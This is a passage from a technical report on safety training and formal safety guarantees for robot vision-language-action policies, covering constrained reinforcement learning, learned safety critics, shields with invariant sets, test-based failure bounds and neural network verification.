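Across 32 test tasks, the original planner completed 21, only one of them safely. After training on paired steps, it completed 19, nine of them safely. Training on whole-run comparisons produced no safe completions, while imitation produced seven. Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the trained planner to keep, which may overstate the improvement. But the improvement was even larger on 138 variants with unfamiliar target objects, where safe completions rose from 5% to 47%. These results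 come from simulators that can detect every violation and return exactly to an earlier state, which is not possible in a real kitchen.

Lee and colleagues also describe CHOP (2026), by Gershom Seneviratne and colleagues, which deals with navigation. People compare alternatives in the same situation by choosing between paths that a robot could take from a single camera image.

### Putting a limit on cost

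In GRAPE, safety is part of a single score, so a better result on the task can make up for a collision. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates the two. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning: in each state $s$ the policy chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for unsafe behaviour and a limit $b$ on the expected total:

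$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one, so later steps get less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 200 steps into a run counts 13% as much as one at the start.

The Lagrangian method solves this problem by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost. Writing $J_r$ for the expected reward and $J_c$ for the expected cost, it looks for

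$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big]$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and then the price changes according to how far the cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change in the penalty weight. While the cost exceeds the limit, the weight rises and the policy becomes more cautious. Once the cost is below the limit, the weight falls and the policy can pursue its task more freely. Developers therefore choose an acceptable cost instead of guessing the right penalty in advance.

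Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, a different team from GRAPE's, applied this method to VLA models. They built a simulated test called Safety-CHORES, in which a mobile robot with an arm works in homes drawn from a set of 150,000 generated scenes. The robot has to find an object (Safety-ObjNav), pick one up (Safety-PickUp), or find one and then pick it up (Safety-Fetch). It incurs cost in five kinds of situation:

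- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something it saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging or displacing fragile objects near its target
- making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The starting policy, SPOC, was trained by imitation. The main comparison is with FLaRe, which improves such a policy through reinforcement learning that rewards only task success. A variant of FLaRe subtracts a safety penalty from the reward. The table gives the success rate and average total cost per episode.

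| Method | ObjNav success | ObjNav cost | PickUp success | PickUp cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation) | 0.430 | 13.504 | 0.860 | 10.288 | 0.140 | 13.970 |
| FLaRe | 0.822 | 12.356 | 0.912 | 7.076 | 0.605 | 43.364 |
| FLaRe with penalty | 0.750 | 4.755 | 0.918 | 7.496 | 0.450 | 18.190 |
| SafeVLA | 0.865 | 1.854 | 0.928 | 0.372 | 0.637 | 8.084 |

SafeVLA's results are strong evidence that a policy can become much safer without becoming less useful. It has the lowest safety cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks. The reported average cost reduction of 83.58% relative to FLaRe matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks. The reductions on the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%.

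The remaining costs are substantial. At 1.854 per episode, a robot that looked for a hundred objects would incur a cost of about 185. More than half of the remaining cost came from hitting things that had moved out of view.

The training scenes contributed much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the navigation training with the same constraint but in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost was 5.01 instead of 1.854, and the success rate fell to 0.645. The robot had met fewer situations where the constraint mattered.

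### Why a limit on average cost permits violations

Suppose the limit is an average of one violation per episode. A robot that commits one violation in each of 100 episodes meets this limit exactly, and so does a robot that completes 99 clean episodes and then commits 100 violations in the next. The constraint treats them as equal, although a hundred consecutive violations could mean an arm that keeps pressing a blade against someone.

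An average does give some information about individual episodes. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode and is never negative, Markov's inequality states that

$$P(C \ge k) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k}$$

SafeVLA counts each violation as 1, so its average of 0.372 violations per episode on Safety-PickUp means at most 37% of test episodes contained a violation. On Safety-Fetch, the average of 8.084 could mean that every episode contained a violation, or that about 8% of episodes contained 100 each and the rest had none.

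A limit of zero would close this gap in principle. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. But the Lagrangian method cannot converge with such a limit while any violation remains possible, and a policy with an ordinary softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. $J_c - b$ would stay positive, so the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising, and the policy would probably move less and less. Zhang and colleagues instead set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's final cost, or about 2.3 on the navigation task. They found that a limit of 10% reduced costs further but could slightly lower the success rate.

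Adding the hazards together also allows one to get worse while the total improves. In the breakdown by hazard, SafeVLA reduced the total cost from FLaRe's 12.01 to 1.77, but the cost from dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These numbers are small, so the rise may be noise. Still, the training objective doesn't guard against such a rise, because it assigns the same cost to touching a hot stove as to bumping into a wall. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and suggest weighting violations by severity in future work.

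### Rare events and unfamiliar conditions

Average cost can be low even if a few runs go very badly, so Zhang and colleagues also examined how costs varied between runs. In their main comparison, no SafeVLA run had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. Training therefore reduced the severity of rare failures as well as the average cost.

But that ceiling did not hold in every test. With new colours in the Safety-Fetch scenes, the average cost rose from 8.084 or 8.984 (the paper gives both) to 15.337, so some runs must have exceeded 10. In Safety-PickUp, new colours raised the cost from 0.372 to 1.816. Different lighting and materials usually had smaller effects, and SafeVLA's costs generally remained well below the other methods' costs under normal conditions.

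The safety benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) varies the scene, instruction and camera image separately. Changing the scene or image makes policies much less safe, while ordinary rewording has a much smaller effect. SafeVLA also handled synonyms in its instructions well. Its navigation cost rose only from 1.854 to 2.510, while FLaRe's rose from 12.356 to 41.475.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots tasks they could almost never complete. FLaRe averaged a cost of 71.68 on these, often because it collided repeatedly while making no progress. SafeVLA averaged 2.20 and tended to stop after exploring for a while. This is one of the best results for safety training, because a robot that can't complete its task is much safer if it stops than if it keeps trying.

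A further test measured cost on five new categories of unsafe behaviour proposed by GPT-4, including collisions with walls and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost was 0.530, against 11.140 for FLaRe. However, the test shows little about hazards that are really different from those in training, because the original five rules already covered 95% to 100% of the violations in the new categories.

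Nearly all this evidence comes from simulation. The team ran a SafeVLA policy on a physical two-armed robot for a pick-up task and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in the simulator. They published videos of these runs, but no violation rate.

### Training with a learned map of danger

A Lagrangian penalty applies everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. *ShieldVLA* applies safety pressure only where a second network, called a critic, predicts danger. For each camera image and action, the critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will later have if it acts as safely as it can from then on. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe.

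If the critic's estimate is above a small threshold, the training step improves only task performance. If it is below the threshold, the step only moves the action towards a higher safety margin, so finishing the task cannot compensate for an unsafe action near danger. This rule is closer to requiring admissible actions than a limit on average cost is, because the critic estimates future safety from the current state.

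The critic still has to learn what counts as dangerous. A vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how near the closest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A simple statistical model then calibrates these scores against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened, so developers do not have to label individual frames.

Across five simulated tasks, the reported costs are 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's. This average seems to assume a cost of zero on the simplest task, in which a small car avoids obstacles. The paper's text gives that cost as zero, but its results table lists 1.3, which lowers the average reduction to about 47%. On the other four tasks, the reductions range from 21% for navigation in Safety-CHORES to 74% for an arm reaching past an obstacle.

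The success rates in these experiments count only runs that reach the goal without any violation, which makes them unusually informative. ShieldVLA succeeded in 32% to 68% of runs, depending on the task, and beat SafeVLA by an average of 13 percentage points. The arm succeeded in 45% of runs.

Switching between the two kinds of training step seems to matter as much as the critic itself. On a task with a small wheeled robot, switching gave a safe success rate of 54%, while using the same critic as an ordinary penalty gave 33%. The penalty method also had a slightly higher safety cost, at 7.8 compared with 6.9.

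The finished policy runs without a shield, despite the name. It also runs without the critic, which therefore cannot stop an unsafe action that training failed to remove. Because the critic learns from the robot's own experience, it is least reliable about dangers the robot rarely encountered. The paper acknowledges that the method needs enough experience near the edge of the safe region, and that this is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

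### What the theorems bound

Two recent papers offer mathematical results that seem to promise more than test scores can. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* concerns PreSa, a method that learns from preferences and from separate safety labels on short segments of behaviour. For a segment $\sigma$ with label $y$ (+1 for safe, −1 for unsafe), PreSa computes the score

$$g_\theta(\sigma, y) = \text{sigmoid}\big(y\,(\psi_\theta(\sigma) - z)\big)$$

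The quantity $\psi_\theta(\sigma)$ measures how much more likely the segment's actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy, and $z$ is its average over the data. The score is high when training has made a safe segment relatively likely or an unsafe one relatively unlikely.

Let $\hat F$ be the average score on $N$ labelled segments and $F$ the expected score on new segments from the same source. If the segments are independent, then with probability at least $1-\tau$,

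$$|F - \hat F| \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the available policies could fit random labels. With 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 0.01, but the complexity term can be much larger for a big network.

A small bound rules out one important failure, in which the policy merely memorises its labelled examples and does badly on similar ones. But $F$ is an average score for telling safe segments from unsafe ones, and a good average does not limit how often the robot commits violations. The bound also applies only to new segments from the same source as the training data. A deployed robot's own actions determine which situations it enters, and some of those situations may be missing from that data. The bound therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that a policy which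 is safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed.

Safety training reduced violations in the experiments but did not eliminate them. In a driving simulator with human feedback, people judged 80% of intersection runs and 73% of U-turns to be safe when the policy was trained only on people's overall preferences. With PreSa, which adds separate safety labels, those figures rose to 87% and 83%, but about one run in seven was still judged unsafe.

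The theorem of Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, concerns how a reward model ranks runs. They consider a crowd of people who have different goals but share the same view of what is unsafe. Each person's reward for a step is a personal part $r_{\text{user}}$, minus a penalty $K$ if the step is unsafe. For runs of $L$ steps, suppose that

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$$

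If a single unsafe step lowers a run's reward by more than $2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|$, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. The personal rewards of two runs can differ by at most that amount, so everyone prefers the safe run, and a model fitted to the pooled comparisons keeps any ranking on which everyone agrees.

This prevents the problem in GRAPE's score, where a run that grazes someone's arm can outrank a harmless failure. But the condition is demanding. If a run has 200 steps and the personal reward is at most 1 per step, the penalty must exceed 400, so speed and convenience can never make up for one unsafe step. This model does not fit an annotator who prefers a faster delivery without noticing how close the knife came. In the experiments, randomly flipping some of the preference labels made the policies less safe.

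Even a perfect ranking of runs does not determine what the robot will do. If training includes the usual KL penalty, every unsafe action the reference policy could take keeps some probability, however low its reward. If developers add a reward for a new task, it could reverse the order of safe and unsafe runs, because the theorem does not establish how far apart their original rewards are. Lin and Brown found that this approach was very sensitive to the relative weight of the two rewards.

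One method uses preferences to train a set of skills, and a second policy learns to choose among them for each new task. In six simulated tasks, its two versions reduced average safety costs to 2% and 3% of the costs from training for the task alone. On two of the tasks, the measured cost was zero to three decimal places. These are small control problems, such as making a simulated body run without entering a forbidden area, and the policies are not VLA models.

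Lin and Brown also prove that any combination of skills preserves safety if each skill is optimal for its learned reward. If the skills are not optimal, the bound on the number of violations grows with how far they fall short. Developers cannot tell from ordinary training results alone whether each skill is optimal in every state, and therefore whether the zero-violation case applies to their robot.

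## What must a formal guarantee state and prove?

A formal guarantee is only as good as the assumptions behind it and the system that enforces it. For a robot foundation policy, a complete guarantee needs seven parts:

1. a specification
2. a model of how the robot moves, with a limit on disturbances
3. a limit on the error in the robot's estimate of its situation
4. a controlled invariant set, in which some action can always keep the robot
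5. a fallback that works from every state in that set
6. enforcement that acts in time and that no command can bypass
7. software that matches the proof

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying hot drinks towards a kitchen counter. It needs some distance to stop, and it must not hit the counter. The safety proof is simple enough to do by hand, but the robot can still crash if any of the guarantee's seven parts is missing.

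### Specification, model and sensing

A formal guarantee needs a specification that states what is to be proved. For the counter, the specification is that the gap between robot and counter must never fall below zero. Safety around people is harder to specify, because no robot can guarantee that nobody will walk into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves several kinds of safety, using software that checks each step of a proof. "Passive safety" requires the robot to have stopped before anything touches it. A robot can meet this requirement by stopping right in front of someone moving too fast to avoid it. "Passive friendly safety" rules this out by also requiring the robot to leave others enough room to brake.

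Robot arms raise a similar choice. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses two specifications based on an industrial standard. One requires the arm to stop completely before it could touch a person. The other permits contact as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below the thresholds for pain and injury. One of the paper's robots feeds a person with a fork, which the first specification would make impossible.

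The second part is a model that predicts what an action will do. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use a general form, which in this report's notation is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad w_t \in W$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action the robot executes and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a push, a slippery patch or an error in the model. The set $W$ contains every disturbance the guarantee covers. If $W$ were unbounded, some disturbance could throw the robot into the counter whatever it did, so no action would be admissible. If $W$ is too small, the proof is still valid, but it applies only to a robot with better brakes or a drier floor than the real one.

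The third part is needed because the robot acts on an estimate of its state. If the estimate could be wrong by any amount, a robot that measures 40 centimetres of clearance might have none. With a limit on the error, the robot can choose an action that is admissible in every state consistent with its measurements. Sometimes few actions qualify. For example, if a post could be slightly left or slightly right of the robot's path, a swerve in either direction works in only one of the two cases, but braking works in both. Römer and colleagues assume limits on sensor delay, on errors in measured position and speed, and on how far the arm strays from its commanded path.

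### A set the robot never has to leave

Let $S$ be the safe set and $V$ a smaller set inside it, which is the fourth part of the guarantee. In symbols, the admissible actions in a state $x$ are

$$A(x) = \{\, a : f(x,a,w) \in V \ \text{ for every } w \in W \,\}$$

$V$ is a controlled invariant set if $A(x)$ contains at least one action for every $x$ in $V$. A state is viable if some strategy can keep the robot in $S$ forever from there under any allowed disturbances. The set of all viable states, the viability kernel, is the largest controlled invariant set inside $S$. A guarantee can use a smaller controlled invariant set inside $S$, but this forbids more actions that would have been harmless. Finding a large one is hard for robots with many joints because the computation required by the most general methods grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

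Without such a set, a robot could pass every check on its next state and still reach a state where it cannot avoid a later violation, as the arm carrying the knife did when it held its speed.

Even when $A(x)$ contains an action, the robot has to find one before the next control deadline. The fifth part, a fallback controller, supplies it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy as one that keeps the robot inside a small terminal set, such as the states in which it is standing still, and can bring the robot into that set from the surrounding states within a fixed time and without leaving $S$. All the states from which it can do this form a controlled invariant set, so a good fallback also provides a usable $V$.

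The robot with the drinks brakes as its fallback. A humanoid in mid-stride could fall if it froze every joint, so its fallback would have to include regaining its balance.

### The proof by induction

If the robot starts in $V$, the disturbances stay in $W$, and the robot executes only admissible actions, then it never leaves $V$ and so never violates the specification.

The proof is by induction on the time step. At step 0 the robot is in $V$ by assumption. Now suppose that it is in $V$ at step $t$. Because $V$ is controlled invariant, $A(x_t)$ contains at least one action, so the robot can execute some $a_t \in A(x_t)$. By the definition of $A(x_t)$, the next state satisfies

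$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t) \in V$$

for whichever $w_t \in W$ occurs. The robot is therefore in $V$ at step $t+1$ as well, and by induction at every later step. Since $V$ lies inside $S$, every one of these states satisfies the specification.

This argument does not depend on the learned policy $\pi_\theta$, which may propose any action as long as a separate component, called a shield, blocks the inadmissible ones. With a working shield, the result holds for a policy trained on preferences, an untrained network or a policy that always proposes the worst action. Developers can also retrain the policy without redoing the proof. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls this property "shield dominance" and notes that it holds for any values of the learned parameters.

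The guarantee can still depend on other learned components. If a neural network estimates where the counter is, the proof assumes but does not prove that the network's errors stay within the sensing limit.

The proof also covers only the moments $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so a robot might clip the corner of the counter between two checks and be clear of it by the next. The admissibility check must therefore cover the whole movement between steps. Mitsch and colleagues do this by including the equations of continuous motion in their proofs.

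### Stopping before the counter

Suppose the robot measures a gap of 0.40 metres with an error of up to 0.05 metres, so the true gap may be only 0.35 metres. The brakes decelerate the robot at $b = 2$ metres per second squared, the shield checks a new action every $\tau = 0.1$ seconds, and the robot's speed $v$ is known exactly.

Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, which here is $v^2/4$. The natural choice for $V$ is the set of states in which the true gap is at least this large. To see that braking keeps the robot in $V$, consider the stopping distance after it has braked for a time $t$ but has not yet stopped:

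$$\frac{(v-bt)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \Big(vt - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the distance travelled while braking. The gap and the stopping distance therefore shrink by the same amount, so a gap that was large enough stays large enough. Braking is admissible everywhere in $V$, so the fallback works even when the distance measurement is poor.

Now suppose the policy proposes to hold the current speed for one more control period. The robot would travel $v\tau$ and then still need room to stop, so the action is admissible if

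$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{4} \le 0.35$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the highest speed that satisfies this is 1.0 metre per second. At that speed, the robot covers 0.10 metres in the control period and 0.25 metres while braking, which uses up the whole gap.

If the robot holds its speed of 1.2 metres per second for the next tenth of a second, it travels 0.12 metres and is still at least 0.23 metres from the counter. A check for collisions in that step alone would therefore approve holding speed. But the robot needs 0.36 metres to stop from that speed, so in the worst case it hits the counter at about 0.7 metres per second with the brakes fully on. Even if the measurement error happened to be in its favour, only 0.33 metres would remain, which is still too short to stop.

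A working shield would have intervened before the robot reached this state. At this gap, a speed of 1.2 metres per second may be outside $V$, because the robot could stop a centimetre too far even if it braked immediately. At 1.1 metres per second, holding speed would need 0.41 metres but braking immediately would need only 0.30, so the shield rejects holding speed and can still brake.

Admissibility depends on the proposed action as well as on the speed. Mitsch and colleagues prove a more general condition, in which the robot may accelerate at a rate $A$ until the next check:

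$$\text{gap} > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \Big(\frac{A}{b}+1\Big)\Big(\frac{A}{2}\tau^2 + \tau v\Big)$$

If $A$ is also 2 metres per second squared, the robot may accelerate fully at 0.8 metres per second but not at 1.0, where it may only hold its speed. Their proof also covers curved paths, and they allow for brakes that deliver only a fraction of the commanded force. If a wet floor halved the braking, a robot at 1.0 metre per second would need 0.60 metres to stop, and the speed limit would fall to 0.74 metres per second.

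### Action chunks and the time between checks

The limit of 1.0 metre per second depends on a check every 0.1 seconds. Many policies move for much longer between observations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems run for as long as 0.5 to 1 second on a single observation. *π0* (2024), which describes an earlier relative of π0.7, reports a new chunk of actions every 0.8 seconds on two kinds of arm and every 0.5 seconds on its other robots.

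If the robot with the drinks held its speed through a 0.8-second chunk without checks, the condition would become

$$0.8v + \frac{v^2}{4} \le 0.35$$

and the speed limit would fall to about 0.39 metres per second. A chunk that slows down by itself could start faster, provided that the shield examines all of it in advance.

The cost is greater when something else can move. Suppose a person may approach at up to $u = 0.5$ metres per second, and the specification is passive safety. The person can keep coming for the whole period $\tau$ and for the $v/b$ seconds it takes to brake, so Mitsch and colleagues add a term for the distance the person covers:

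$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + u\Big(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\Big) \le 0.35$$

The table gives the highest speed the robot can hold under each condition.

| Time between checks | Speed limit, fixed counter | Speed limit, approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 s | 1.18 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 1.00 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.55 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.8 s | 0.39 m/s | none |

In the last row, the person could cover 0.40 metres before the next check. This is more than the guaranteed gap, so the robot is not allowed to move towards the person at all.

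Stale chunks cause failures in real tasks as well. In a *REACT* (2026) experiment, a robot kept pouring rice after the level had passed the target mark because it kept executing the chunk without a new observation. The same mistake with boiling water could burn someone.

Running a policy more often can make it worse at its task. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han et al., 2026) tested the VLA model π0.5 on moving objects. One version barely moved during the first steps of each chunk of actions. When it replanned sooner, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start and the robot never got going. Some robots also stood still while the policy computed each new chunk, so shorter chunks meant more waiting. With ten steps per chunk, policies that waited succeeded in 20% of trials on a conveyor belt, while methods that computed the next chunk during the movement reached 60%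 to 75%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the need for long chunks to policies' short memory. Human demonstrators act partly on what happened earlier, while most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. When the team gave policies a long enough history, the best performers were those that replanned most often. Long unchecked chunks may therefore be a temporary feature of robot policies.

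A guarantee is possible without that, because the shield can run at a different rate from the policy. Römer and colleagues turn each chunk into a planned path and check it 1,000 times a second, using fresh measurements of nearby objects. In the counter example, this would raise the speed limit from 0.39 to 1.18 metres per second without changing the policy.

### Enforcement and software

A frequent check is useless if commands can bypass it. The shield must make the final decision before any command reaches the motors, including commands from remote operators and recovery routines. Learned components must not be able to overrule it. Zhong and colleagues point out that their result does not hold in any system where a learned confidence score can admit an action that the shield has rejected.

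The shield also needs a rule for when the check on a new action doesn't finish by the deadline. Executing the unchecked action would break the induction, so the robot must execute something it has already verified. Römer and colleagues keep a verified stopping motion ready, and the robot follows the most recent one whenever a new check fails. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) similarly has the robot continue with its previous plan when the optimiser finds no new safe one. The previous plan ends in a terminal set known to be safe.

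Finally, the guarantee needs a proof that the code correctly implements the algorithm. The theorem is only about the mathematical objects $f$, $V$ and $A(x)$, so it stays true even if a programmer confuses centimetres with metres and the robot hits the counter. Mitsch and colleagues prove that an obstacle-avoidance algorithm keeps a moving robot safe, and they cite separate work proving that a C program correctly implements it.

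They also use ModelPlex, a tool that generates monitoring code from the verified model and proves the code correct. The monitor compares successive measurements with the model. If an obstacle has moved faster than the assumed maximum, for instance, the monitor triggers an emergency stop. This catches some false assumptions while the robot is running, but the monitor can detect a fast obstacle only after the obstacle has moved, which may be too late.

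### Worst cases and probabilities

The counter proof assumes that measurement error never exceeds 5 centimetres, but real sensor noise often has no such limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.25 centimetres, about 3 in 100,000 measurements will be off by more than 5 centimetres in the dangerous direction. At ten measurements a second, that is about nine in an eight-hour day. Nearly all of these errors would be harmless, because the robot is seldom at its speed limit in front of a counter, but the worst-case guarantee covers none of them. Mitsch and colleagues note that with a probabilistic limit on error, their theorems would give a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

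A probabilistic guarantee makes this explicit. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, a robot in $V$ remains there with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then over $N$ steps

$$P(\text{the robot never leaves } V) \ge (1-\delta)^N \ge 1 - N\delta$$

The worst-case induction holds for any number of steps, but the probabilistic bound weakens with each one. A robot running for eight hours at ten steps a second takes 288,000 steps. To guarantee less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving $V$ in that time, the probabilistic bound requires $\delta$ to be about $3.5 \times 10^{-12}$.

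Worst-case guarantees have a different drawback, because the robot must act as if every allowed disturbance will happen at the worst moment. In one configuration that Mitsch and colleagues calculate, obstacles can move at 2 metres per second and a doorway leaves 0.25 metres of clearance, so the robot's maximum speed there is zero. A probabilistic guarantee could let it through by giving little weight to very unlikely obstacle movements.

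Schoellig and colleagues describe an even weaker guarantee, a limit on expected cost like the one SafeVLA uses in training. It bounds the average cost but does not ensure invariance, meaning that the system always stays within a safe set.

### Safe robots that do not finish

A robot that never leaves its charging station will never hit the counter, and it meets every condition of the induction proof because the proof doesn't require it to deliver the drinks. Reaching a goal is a separate property, called liveness, and it needs its own proof. Safety and liveness can conflict. Mitsch and colleagues let the robot brake at any time in their safety proofs, but they have to restrict that freedom to prove that it reaches a waypoint before a deadline.

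Many shields also approve an action only if the robot could execute it and then safely switch to the fallback. Kim, Menon and colleagues explain that such a shield may intervene even when the policy would have stayed safe on its own. For example, if the policy was about to turn away from the counter, the shield might still reject its action because braking in a straight line would not stop the robot in time.

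Safety shields can severely reduce task completion. Römer and colleagues tested three simulated tasks with an object moving around the table. An unprotected controller completed 91% of the runs on average. A common kind of shield, which pushes the arm away from danger, cut this to 4% because it moved the arm into positions absent from the policy's training data. Their method, which slows the arm along its planned path, completed 69% or 72%, depending on the specification.

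An action can also be admissible and still leave the policy no way to finish the task safely. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a "safe dead end" in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses its fallback. The quality of the learned components affects task success, though the safety proof does not depend on it. In their simulated tests, using a learned model to rank the actions the shield allowed raised the success rate by 7 percentage points over the shield alone.

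## Can testing or network verification supply the guarantee?

Neither testing nor network verification can yet supply the guarantee for a complete robot foundation policy. Tests put an upper bound on how often a policy fails, but that bound never reaches zero. Network verification can prove that a network produces no forbidden output for any input in a given set. However, it works only on networks far smaller than VLA models, and it needs a mathematical description of the input set. Nobody has such a description for a set like "every camera image with a person in it".

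### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy has an unknown probability $p$ of committing a violation in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

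| Clean episodes | Upper bound on violation rate | Robot time at one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 208 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.7 years |

A hundred robots could complete the testing in the last row in three weeks if no violations occurred. One violation would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million episodes.

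The third row corresponds to "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider the testing this needs infeasible. In their own trial, which is more typical in size, a real robot with its safety system switched on ran 18 episodes without a collision. That result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

Simulators make it practical to run millions of episodes, but the bound then applies to the simulator. Any bound from testing applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. Suppose 1% of real episodes involve a toddler on the floor and none of the test episodes did. The robot might fail every time a toddler is there, so its real violation rate could be 1% even after three million tests without a violation.

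The bound also applies only to the weights that were tested, so retraining the policy resets the trial count $n$ to zero. Most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but the $3/n$ formula doesn't account for that. Updates can also backfire, as with the Llama model that refused fewer than half as many unsafe requests after training intended to make it refuse them.

### Proving a property for every input

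Formal verification of a neural network covers a whole set of inputs at once. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$\forall x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

A network verifier may prove that every input in $X$ has an output in $Y$, find a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$), or stop without an answer.

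The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. For a layer $y = Wx + b$ whose inputs lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the bounds as

$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b$$

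$W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The lower bound multiplies each positive weight by the smallest possible value of its input and each negative weight by the largest.

Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The output is $z = y_1 + y_2$. Suppose $z$ sets the speed of an arm and must not exceed 3. The network meets this limit because $x_2$ cancels, leaving $z = 2x_1$, which never exceeds 2. But interval propagation bounds each neuron within $[-2, 2]$ and adds these bounds without accounting for the neurons' shared inputs. The resulting bound on $z$, $[-4, 4]$, is correct but too loose to prove that the speed stays within the limit.

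Branch-and-bound refinement splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. If $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, then $y_1$ is at most 2 and $y_2$ at most 1, so $z$ is at most 3. If $x_2$ lies between −1 and 0, the two bounds swap and $z$ is again at most 3. The two pieces cover every input, which proves the property. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds, because a piece of width $w$ limits $z$ to $2 + w$.

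Better methods avoid some of this splitting. CROWN, for instance, expresses each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so $x_2$ cancels. Splitting may still be needed for activation functions such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier has to approximate or consider both cases. Fifty such neurons can produce $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

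Approximations also get looser with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for part of the calculation, the output bounds differed from CROWN's by more than 700 on a six-layer network, but barely differed on a two-layer one.

### How large the verified networks are

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The developers of the second-place verifier built it with Claude Code in two months. Verifiers also have bugs, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

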